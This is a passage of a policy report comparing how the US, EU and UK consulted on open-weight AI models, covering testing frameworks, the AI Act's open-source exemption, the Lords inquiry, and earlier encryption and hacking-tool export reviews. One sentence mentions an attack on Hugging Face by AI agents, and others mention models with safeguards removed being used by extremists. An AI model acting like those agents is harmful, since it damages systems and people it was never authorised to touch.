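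The proposed American initiative would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. It would also give them lawful access to leading American models for training, possibly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Uren supported the initiative but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to resist the access to their models, since new competitors could use it to catch up.

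Before the report came out, one company, Cursor, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The investigation may have encouraged this, but so may Cursor's purchase in August by SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models.

### The unpublished testing framework

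In a June 2026 order, the Trump administration asked companies to submit their strongest models for testing before release, and officials settled on a framework for these tests in August. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework was voluntary and exempted American companies' open-weight models, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The Straits Times reported that the tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models either.

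Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions and the details of successful attacks secret, but they could publish the list of models the framework covers without revealing any tests.

Officials have not published a reason for the exemption, but several are plausible. Chinese developers might refuse to submit their models, and CAISI can download the weights once they are public. Officials may also have wanted to avoid delaying American open-weight developers, who are trying to catch up with Chinese competitors. But testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered this.

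### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Companies made their case while officials were considering restrictions. By late July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the administration also seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign organisations.

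The July letter began with about two dozen signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and gained many more. The signatories asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, as quoted in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

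Most of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services, and many signatories want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder pointed out. Google also develops its own open-weight models. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the letter, sells chips that run both open and closed models, so it gains when more companies run AI themselves.

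The letter does not mention China, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The omission was convenient for the signatories, many of whom would be directly hurt by a rule against all open weights. But the White House reportedly preferred to ban particular Chinese models, and a general defence of openness does not answer the argument for doing so. CNAS opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wanted the government and industry to build the evidence they need to manage those risks, while the United States acted directly to weaken China's AI developers.

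Anthropic did not ask for a ban either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Amodei asked for export controls on advanced chips, measures against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

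These requests would also help Anthropic's business. Limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese competitors that charge much less. Anthropic has a specific complaint about distillation, because a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's models. A common testing rule might also be harder on open-weight developers, who would have to show that a model was safe with its safeguards removed, though that extra burden is justified if the danger is real.

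Both sides reject a general ban, so they agree on more than they appear to in public. They differ most over whether the government should require a test before a powerful model's release, and what should happen if the model fails. A test that blocks publication when a model fails becomes a ban on releasing that model's weights, while a test without consequences produces information but may not prevent harm. A public consultation could have asked both sides which kind of test they wanted and at what level of capability it should apply.

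Companies may also tell officials something different from what they say publicly. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI had signed the July letter, which is consistent with that lobbying if the company objects only to Chinese models, as its 2025 comment to OSTP suggests. Outsiders could read that comment in full, but they know about the private lobbying only through press reports.

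The lobbying continued after the House report. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies across the economy benefit from the models' lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill from Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models. Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it five days later.

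The department would have to support the adoption and use of American open models, including by identifying barriers and coordinating with American companies, according to Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). It would also have to make regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries, as Global Times reported. The first duty resembles the task the AI Action Plan had already given NTIA, but putting it into law would make it harder for a later president to drop.

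Global Times, which has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, accused the bill's supporters of a double standard. The criticism is partly fair. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on its developer's nationality, and regular warnings about foreign models alone could lead Americans to think domestic ones are safe. Separate warnings about censorship or deliberately hidden flaws are easier to justify, because a foreign government may be able to pressure a developer.

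The bill still needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the House and the Senate, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate AI companies, among other subjects. A new committee could therefore use the House report's evidence in its own investigation, or ask the companies different questions.

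### What closed routes gain and lose

The clearest gain is access to evidence that nobody would put in a public docket. NTIA told commenters to leave out confidential information, but the House committees could read companies' internal evaluations and hear classified briefings. The Homeland Security Committee also held closed demonstrations. At one in May, Anthropic showed members how Mythos finds software flaws. At another, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security presented AI models without safeguards and reported that extremists were increasingly using them. Public demonstrations might have taught the same techniques to people who would misuse them.

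Public consultation was sometimes faster than closed work. The House committees took 205 days from announcing their investigation to publishing the report. The White House published the AI Action Plan 167 days after asking the public for comments, even though it received more than 10,000. The Energy Department moved much faster because its request was narrow, seeking specific contributions to a project it had already approved.

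Outsiders have fewer chances to correct mistakes when officials hear evidence in private. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a public article that restricting open models would threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Part of its evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, which it wrongly attributed to Anthropic's Claude instead of OpenAI's agents. Any reader can spot that error and decide how much it weakens the argument, but if a lobbyist made the same mistake in a private meeting, only the people in the room could correct it.

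The later evidence also came from a narrower range of people. The Energy Department sought people who could help build models, and the House committees concentrated on companies that used them. The July letter came from companies that mostly sell models or build on them. NTIA had also heard from civil society groups and biosecurity researchers. Such groups could have written to OSTP in 2025, but its request gave them no particular reason to discuss open weights.

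An open docket lets outsiders compare a decision with the evidence, which they cannot do for the August testing framework. It does not guarantee that officials will use what they receive, as the Action Plan's lack of attribution shows. Officials can also keep sensitive material confidential and publish the rest. The House committees published their findings and put classified material in an annex, and in January 2025 BIS accepted confidential evidence from companies that also filed a public version. The White House could have used either arrangement to ask which models its tests should cover.

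## How have the European Union and the United Kingdom consulted on open-source AI?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already gave some open-weight models a partial exemption, so the European Commission's 2025 public consultation could deal only with how the exemption works and which models qualify. The United Kingdom has no such law. A House of Lords committee took evidence on open and closed models in 2023, and the government responded to its recommendations without making a rule.

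### What the AI Act exempts

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that largely overlaps with foundation models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build products on their model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*.

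| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
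| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

*Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, describes the exemption as relief from transparency duties. People can already examine an open model, so there is less need to make its developer describe it. But weights don't reveal what data the developer used, so the duties on copyright and training content remain.

Lawmakers decided that an open licence was not a good enough reason to excuse a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. A common estimate of training computation is

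operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. No licence could earn it the exemption.

Under the Act, a developer may publish the weights of such a model but must assess and reduce its risks. These duties are most effective before release, when the developer can still change the model or keep it private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks that remain after release.

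### The 2025 consultation on guidelines

The European Commission's consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, about as long as NTIA's. It invited developers, companies that build on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities to respond, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its questions included what counts as a general-purpose model, who the provider is when several companies are involved, and what it means to place a model on the market. The Commission's AI Office published draft guidelines the day the consultation opened, as Wilson Sonsini (2025) noted, so respondents had a text to criticise, which NTIA had not provided. The draft also covered the open-source exemption, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

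Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Companies therefore had a practical reason to argue over the wording. A developer that disagrees with the Commission's reading can challenge it in court, but only by risking an enforcement case.

The clearest change between the draft and the final text was in the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. According to Lewis Silkin's *Commission seek AI guideline guidance* (2025), the draft presumed that a model able to generate text or images qualified if its training took more than 10²² operations, although a developer could rebut this by showing that the model had a narrower function. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that the final guidelines raised the figure to 10²³.

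Training a language model with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² operations by the estimate above. That is just over the draft's threshold but well below the final one, so the model's developer would probably have none of the duties in the table. The higher threshold helps a small open-weight developer more than the exemption, which would have left the copyright and training-summary duties in place.

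The higher threshold helps small closed models as much as small open ones. It may also have exempted some small image generators, the type of model behind the best-documented harm in NTIA's report. That probably reduces safety very little, since documentation and a summary of training data would do little to stop someone from making sexual images of an acquaintance.

### Which licences qualify

Many models that people call open source fail the Commission's test. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires an additional licence once a product exceeds a certain number of active users, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. This clause disqualifies the licence, even though very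 few companies are that large. Some recent Chinese licences fail because of similar terms.

The strict test is well justified because a user threshold lets a developer benefit from outsiders' improvements while keeping its biggest competitors from using the model, much as the ACLU had warned NTIA. The drawback is that a developer who publishes weights under a nearly open licence gets no more relief than one who publishes nothing, even though outsiders can study the published model far more thoroughly.

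A qualifying developer also must not make money from the model itself, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Act's preamble defines this broadly to include charging for technical support or for a platform related to the model, and collecting users' personal data for most purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Read literally, that would exclude many companies that give weights away and make money from services. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, allow a developer to sell optional services as long as people can get and use the model without paying.

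The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, 57 days after comments closed and 15 days before the duties began to apply. A company that learned from the guidelines that its licence did not qualify had those 15 days to change the licence or prepare the documentation.

### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code with four working groups and released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, so participants could see whether each draft included their suggestions. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025) noted that the Commission published the final code on 10 July, which was more than two months late.

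Most of the code matters to open-weight developers only if their models pose systemic risk. Its security rules require signatories to protect such a model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As under BIS's export rule, each more capable open-weight release can therefore exempt some closed models from these rules.

Meta refused to sign the code, PPC Land reported. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

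### The 2026 call for evidence

In January 2026 the Commission asked how to promote open-source technology in general. CADE's *European Commission launches consultation on building open digital ecosystems in the EU* (2026) reports that it accepted evidence from 6 January to 3 February for an initiative meant to strengthen European open-source technology and reduce dependence on digital infrastructure from outside the EU. Interoperable Europe's *Europe seeking input for its Open Source strategy* (2026) invited developers, foundations, companies, public bodies, academics and civil society to send "concrete evidence and examples". The Commission planned to respond in the first quarter of 2026 with a Communication, a policy document that does not bind companies.

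The European Commission's *Commission opens call for evidence on Open-Source Digital Ecosystems* (2026) describes the open-source sector as particularly important to technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run its digital services without relying on foreign suppliers. Because the Commission had already decided that open source was good for Europe, the call was a poor way to learn about the risks of releasing weights, as was the White House's 2025 request on its AI Action Plan.

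The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, questioned whether open-weight models would achieve that. Its paper *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, which has the same title as the initiative, argued that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. It noted that Mistral does not compete with the most advanced developers and that Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, against about 75% for the United States. It proposed using the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to reduce the dependence, and building defences against the misuse of models that Europe does not control.

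The new dependency would be milder than relying on a hosted American service, since users keep the weights they have downloaded. Despite this dependency, the Centre's proposal is more useful than a general call for openness because it treats model supply and the risk of misuse as separate problems, each needing its own spending.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry into large language models in July 2023 and accepted written evidence until 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came out on 2 February 2024, 19 days before NTIA released its questions. In one chapter, the committee considered whether the government should favour open or closed models.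 It called the open ones "open access" because people disagreed about the meaning of "open source".

Witnesses who favoured open models talked mainly about competition. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that past inaction had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Neil Lawrence, a professor at Cambridge, said that open-source software had let Google compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet, and that large technology companies now wanted closed systems to avoid similar competition. Microsoft and Google told the committee that they generally supported open technology but said powerful open models needed more safeguards.

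Getty Images, which licenses photographs, opposed exemptions that would leave "gaps in the fabric of regulations" for open models. It has an obvious interest in copyright, and the EU chose not to exempt open models from its copyright requirements. OpenUK, which represents open-technology businesses, wanted rules that distinguished between kinds of openness, which it compared to cars and lorries.

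The committee's best example of misuse was Meta's first LLaMA model, which someone leaked on the online forum 4chan. Users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded takedown notices. The committee also noted that spies, hackers and unhappy employees could expose a closed model's weights. The LLaMA leak is an example of both misuse and exposure, since Meta had not intended to make the weights public.

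Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them in their current state, but that he worried about what the next generation would let malicious people do. NTIA made a similar distinction between existing and future models in its July 2024 report.

The committee concluded that a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without favouring open or closed models, and to avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open models. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, to find ways of identifying and tracking released models, standardise their documentation, and review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

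These requests were more specific than NTIA's because the committee named the body that should carry them out. It also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and described reliance on voluntary promises as naïve. The committee expected open models to spread but thought they were unlikely to overtake the best closed models within three years. That forecast has held up well so far, as open models were still several months behind in 2026.

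The committee also feared that officials without enough technical knowledge would come to rely on a small group of companies for advice. It asked for stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest in the science department and the AI Safety Institute.

### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, answered in a letter and report dated 17 April 2024. Donelan (2024) agreed that open-source AI would promote competition and innovation, and said any future measures against highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to protect valuable open-source work. She said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks, though it expected every country to need some binding rules eventually.

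Donelan's reply dealt with all seven findings and recommendations on open and closed models in three paragraphs. She pointed to a bill that would strengthen the competition regulator, but neither accepted nor rejected the proposal to make competition an explicit aim. In the section on risk, she described the government's risk register and the AI Safety Institute's testing plans, but did not say whether the institute would track released models or review which weights were safe to publish.

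Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote back on 2 May. The committee's *Committee publishes Government response to Large Language Models report* (2024) called for more action on competition and copyright. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after a change of government, and Lord Vallance replied for the new Labour administration, as Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records. A committee can make ministers answer in public and point out what they have left out, but it has no power to make them act.

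### The British position in 2026

Ministers have since claimed little power over model releases. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that UK AISI considered a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" and that laws for particular sectors give powers, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

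That approach works for a hospital that uses an open-weight model, because health regulators already supervise the hospital, but it works badly against a criminal who runs the same model on a private computer. No regulator is watching the criminal, and by then it is too late to prevent the model's release.

Later in 2026 Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but they were not obliged to comply. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the government's accompanying pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

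Open-weight models can also make it harder for the police to get evidence. Investigators can ask the company behind a closed model for records of what a suspect did. If the suspect ran an open-weight model at home, the only records may be on the suspect's own computer, and there may be none. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the government should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. It accepts that most documented criminal use has involved closed models.

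Rented servers are a harder case because a cloud company may control the machine without ever seeing the prompts. Officials need to know what they can require the company to keep or hand over, and under which warrant. In 2024, Donelan said the Home Office was working to ensure that law enforcement kept the lawful access it needed to identify criminal misuse of AI. More than two years later, RUSI was still asking for guidance. A consultation could usefully ask police, cloud companies and civil liberties groups about these questions, because the answers affect the privacy of everyone who runs a model on a rented machine.

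### How the European and British exercises differ from NTIA's

| Exercise | Text put forward for comment | Public account of the replies | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | None, only questions | Endnotes citing more than 50 submissions | None |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Draft guidelines | No summary among the documents published with the final text | None directly, but the guidelines interpret a binding law |
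| Lords committee, 2023–24 | None, only questions | A report that attributes arguments to named witnesses | None, but the government replied |

The European Commission's consultation had the greatest legal consequences, but its responses were the least publicly documented. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the final text in 24 languages and the decision approving it, but no summary of the replies. The threshold rose tenfold between the draft and the final version, but those documents do not show who asked for the increase. By contrast, anyone can read the comments NTIA received, but not an earlier draft of its advice.

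The Lords report is the easiest of the three to check because its footnotes identify the witnesses who made the arguments it describes, and their evidence is online. The committee could cite witnesses this way partly because it had far fewer contributors than NTIA and did not need other departments to approve its text.

The existing law also limited which comments the Commission could act on. Respondents could object that 10²⁵ operations was the wrong limit for the open-source exemption, or that dangerous weights should stay private, but the Commission could not change the Act through guidelines. NTIA's commenters could question whether any restriction was justified. The Commission's respondents could still argue about a specific number or licence term, and within weeks the Commission's answer would affect what companies had to do.

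## How do these consultations compare with reviews of encryption and hacking tools?

Earlier American reviews of encryption and hacking tools each had something that NTIA's consultation lacked. Most members of the expert committee that studied encryption in the 1990s had security clearances, so they could weigh secret evidence. When the Commerce Department consulted on hacking tools in 2015, it published a draft rule, and commenters showed in detail how it would hurt people who defend computer networks. The government then dropped the draft and renegotiated the international agreement behind it.

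Officials reviewing encryption and hacking tools, like those consulting on open-weight models, had to decide whether to restrict software that anyone could copy and that both criminals and their potential victims wanted.

### The 1996 encryption study

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s, banks, companies and ordinary computer users wanted it, but the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared that criminals would use encryption to hide evidence.

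In November 1993 Congress told the Defense Department to request a study from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and technology. The study had to cover national security, law enforcement, business and privacy. Congress also required full cooperation from defence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

A 16-member committee led by Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee included a retired NSA official, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman, and people from Citicorp, AT&T and a health data organisation. Some members had long careers in government, and others were deeply suspicious of it. The Defense and Commerce Departments, which both had an interest in the result,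 paid for the study, but the council excluded anyone with a direct and substantial financial stake from the committee.

The full committee met for 23 days. It held public sessions in San Francisco and Washington, and read nearly 100 emails sent in response to an online appeal. Outside reviewers also sent hundreds of suggestions and criticisms on an early draft, so the committee could correct mistakes before publication.

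Thirteen committee members had clearances and received classified briefings. Officials had often defended encryption policy by saying that critics would agree if they knew the secrets, a claim no outsider could disprove. The cleared members concluded that the classified information mattered for particular operations but not for the general direction of policy. For example, officials dealing with particular countries need to know which ones spy on American companies, but someone designing an export rule needs to know only that some do. The committee published its whole report, with no classified annex.

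The committee could not prove that the agencies had told it everything. But several members already knew the agencies' secret work and heard nothing that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had strong reason to present their best evidence. Once they had assured the committee that it had heard everything relevant, they could no longer claim that hidden facts would change its mind.

### What the committee recommended

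In *Opening Statement*, Dam (1996) presented the committee's findings to reporters on 30 May 1996. The committee had concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that no law should ban any form of encryption within the United States. It advised that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", so that intelligence agencies would have time to adapt. NTIA later hoped to use the time available for policymaking in a similar way.

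Unlike NTIA, the committee proposed a threshold. Companies could already export some software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, and the committee wanted the same treatment for products that used the Data Encryption Standard, which has a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tries them all needs

2^(56 − 40) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as long. Someone had already broken a 40-bit message with a single workstation in about a week. At that speed, a 56-bit message would take more than 1,200 years.

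That protection would not last, because computers were getting faster. The National Research Council committee assumed that their speed doubled every 18 months, which would eliminate the advantage in 24 years, and a wealthy attacker with many machines could succeed much sooner. It therefore expected the standard to suit most businesses for about a decade and wanted the government to raise the threshold periodically.

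Before exporting under the easier rules, companies would have to give the government their products' full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a confidentiality agreement. Approved foreign companies could buy stronger products if they promised to hand over readable copies of their data when American authorities lawfully requested them.

The committee also wanted faster licensing, because decisions could take months or even years, while a sale might take days or weeks. Export controls had also weakened products at home, because companies that wanted to sell one version worldwide often gave American customers the weaker encryption. A review of foreign threats alone could easily have missed this effect.

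### How published source code became exempt

In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, an author could export source code, the human-readable text of a program, in a printed book without a licence but needed one to export the same code on a disk. Posting it online also counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad.

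Daniel Bernstein was already challenging the controls in a lawsuit he filed in February 1995. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, along with a paper and instructions in English. Officials told him he needed a licence for all three, although they later dropped the claim about the paper.

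In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They found the licensing system to be an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

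The judges cited the 1996 study as evidence that companies had a strong incentive not to criticise the licensing system in public, because they depended on its officials. A company that hopes to get a licence or avoid a new rule may be just as careful in its public response to a consultation.

The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought exporting source code was closer to conduct than to speech. He wrote that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to protect their messages and had no interest in discussing how it worked.

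In September 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing, the government amended its rules in January 2000 to let the Commerce Department exempt "publicly available" encryption source code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Authors still had to notify the Commerce Department and the NSA when they published, and Bernstein's lawyers objected to this too, as Information Security News reported.

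Unlike the committee's plan, the exemption depended on whether code was public rather than on how strong the encryption was. The committee's advice may have made officials more willing to relax the rules, but the timing suggests the lawsuit had more to do with this change. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

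The case went back to the lower court, which ended it in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the judge found Bernstein had no standing to sue. Bernstein's own website, cr.yp.to, instead gives the reason as ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet ready for a court to decide.

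### What Bernstein means for model weights

*Bernstein* supports a right to publish weights less strongly than people often assume. The withdrawn opinion does not bind any court. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but weights are not source code. They are billions of numbers that a computer uses directly to produce output, and nobody can learn much by reading them.

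In that respect weights are closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein had not published any and the court had no evidence about its use in expressing ideas. It also said that much software surely was not expressive. A developer defending open weights would need to supply such evidence for weights, perhaps by showing that researchers publish them so that others can check a scientific result. Nelson's objection would also be harder to answer, since most people who download a model want to use it.

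A government that wanted to restrict weights could still learn from the majority's criticisms of the licensing system. Clear criteria, a firm deadline and a right to go to court would fix the faults the majority found. NTIA's proposed standard, that risks "substantially outweigh" benefits, would leave officials wide discretion unless they also set measurable thresholds. A consultation could test those thresholds before a court had to review them.

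### The 2015 draft rule on hacking tools

In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed to control exports of "intrusion software". They were responding to the sale of spyware and internet monitoring systems, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

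The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its plan for applying the agreement on 20 May 2015. The plan, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, would require companies to get a licence to export the listed tools anywhere except Canada. It covered products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network to find weak points. It also covered private research on how to exploit software flaws. BIS would normally refuse a licence for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

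The law did not require BIS to consult, because the rule involved foreign and military affairs. BIS did so because it did not know what the rule would do to businesses. It gave people two months, twice as long as NTIA later allowed, and asked four practical questions:

- How many more licence applications would a company have to make each year?
- How many of its applications would be for "deemed exports", such as showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States?
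- Would the rule harm legitimate research on software flaws or a company's ability to protect networks, and if so, how?
- How long would it take to answer the technical questions on the application?

BIS later said it had received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register lists 264 from the government's online portal. BIS also accepted comments by email and on paper, which may explain the difference.

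The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections to the rule into three. Many commenters wrote that the rule covered far more than intended and that it described the tools inaccurately. Many also said it would require licences for routine work that made networks safer. The most serious objection was that controls on the technology for developing intrusion software could cripple defensive research.

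Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a program made in Germany. To get it repaired, the researcher may have to show the German company exactly how an attacker could exploit it. Under the draft, that explanation could count as controlled technology, so the researcher might have to wait for a licence while criminals looked for the same flaw. Privacy International supported controls on spyware but also warned that the draft did not clearly protect security research.

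### From the draft to the 2021 rule

BIS could not solve the problem by rewriting its own rule alone, because some of the faulty wording came from an international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 and won changes in December 2017. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, with another comment period. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay described in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022).

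| Subject | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Licence required everywhere except Canada | No licence for most destinations, with limits on some governments and private users |
| Sharing details of software flaws | No exclusion for defensive work | Excluded when people exchange technology to report flaws or respond to attacks |
| Software that works with intrusion tools | Any software specially designed to communicate with them, among other functions | A narrower "command and control" test, with an exclusion for basic updates |
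| Expected effect | "Unknown to BIS" | 120 of 980 shipments in existing product categories would need a licence, based on 2020 exports |

The no-licence rule does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use a tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. This condition addresses the harm more directly than the draft did, because the same penetration-testing product can protect a network or break into it.

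The corrected American rule took effect more than eight years after the 2013 agreement. In the meantime, the government lacked the specific controls on spyware that it had agreed to adopt, although BIS noted that it already controlled many of the tools because they contained encryption. An open consultation before 2013, with questions as broad as NTIA's, might have revealed the problem while negotiators could still change the text easily.

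### What a draft adds

The 2015 consultation had more effect than NTIA's, though both received similar numbers of comments. Security companies could apply the 2015 draft to their own work and show where it would fail, while NTIA's open questions drew many general arguments for or against openness.

Some of NTIA's commenters provided detail without a draft rule to respond to, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology did about academic laboratories. But if NTIA had published a hosted-access rule as one option, other laboratories could have said what hosting would cost them, and Barrett and other supporters of staged release could have proposed an exemption for small research groups.

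BIS could also make binding rules, so companies had more to lose by staying silent. It consulted security firms, banks and other agencies directly, and members of Congress criticised the draft. It is therefore impossible to credit the written comments alone with the change.

A draft can also narrow a discussion too much. BIS received far fewer comments on its proposed controls on internet surveillance systems than on hacking tools. The surveillance controls may have been better written, or few of the people foreign governments monitor may have known about an American export notice or had a reason to answer it. An agency that published a draft on open weights would also have to seek out comments from potential victims of misuse.

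A sensible sequence would be to start with open questions, as NTIA did, then publish a draft to expose mistakes in the remedy.

### What cleared experts could add

NTIA had no equivalent of the 1996 committee to weigh evidence too sensitive for its public docket. The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 received classified briefings, but elected politicians from the same party chaired both committees. A committee that includes open-weight developers, security officials and civil liberties experts would have a better chance of persuading people who distrust either the government or the companies.

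A cleared committee studying open-weight models might not reach the same conclusion about secrecy as the 1996 encryption review. What encryption did was already public knowledge in 1996, and the secrets mostly concerned who was using it and how intelligence agencies responded. With an advanced model, the capability itself may be secret. If classified tests showed that a model helped amateurs make a biological weapon, that result would be central to any decision about releasing its weights. The committee could confirm that the tests were sound and say how much the model helped without publishing the method.

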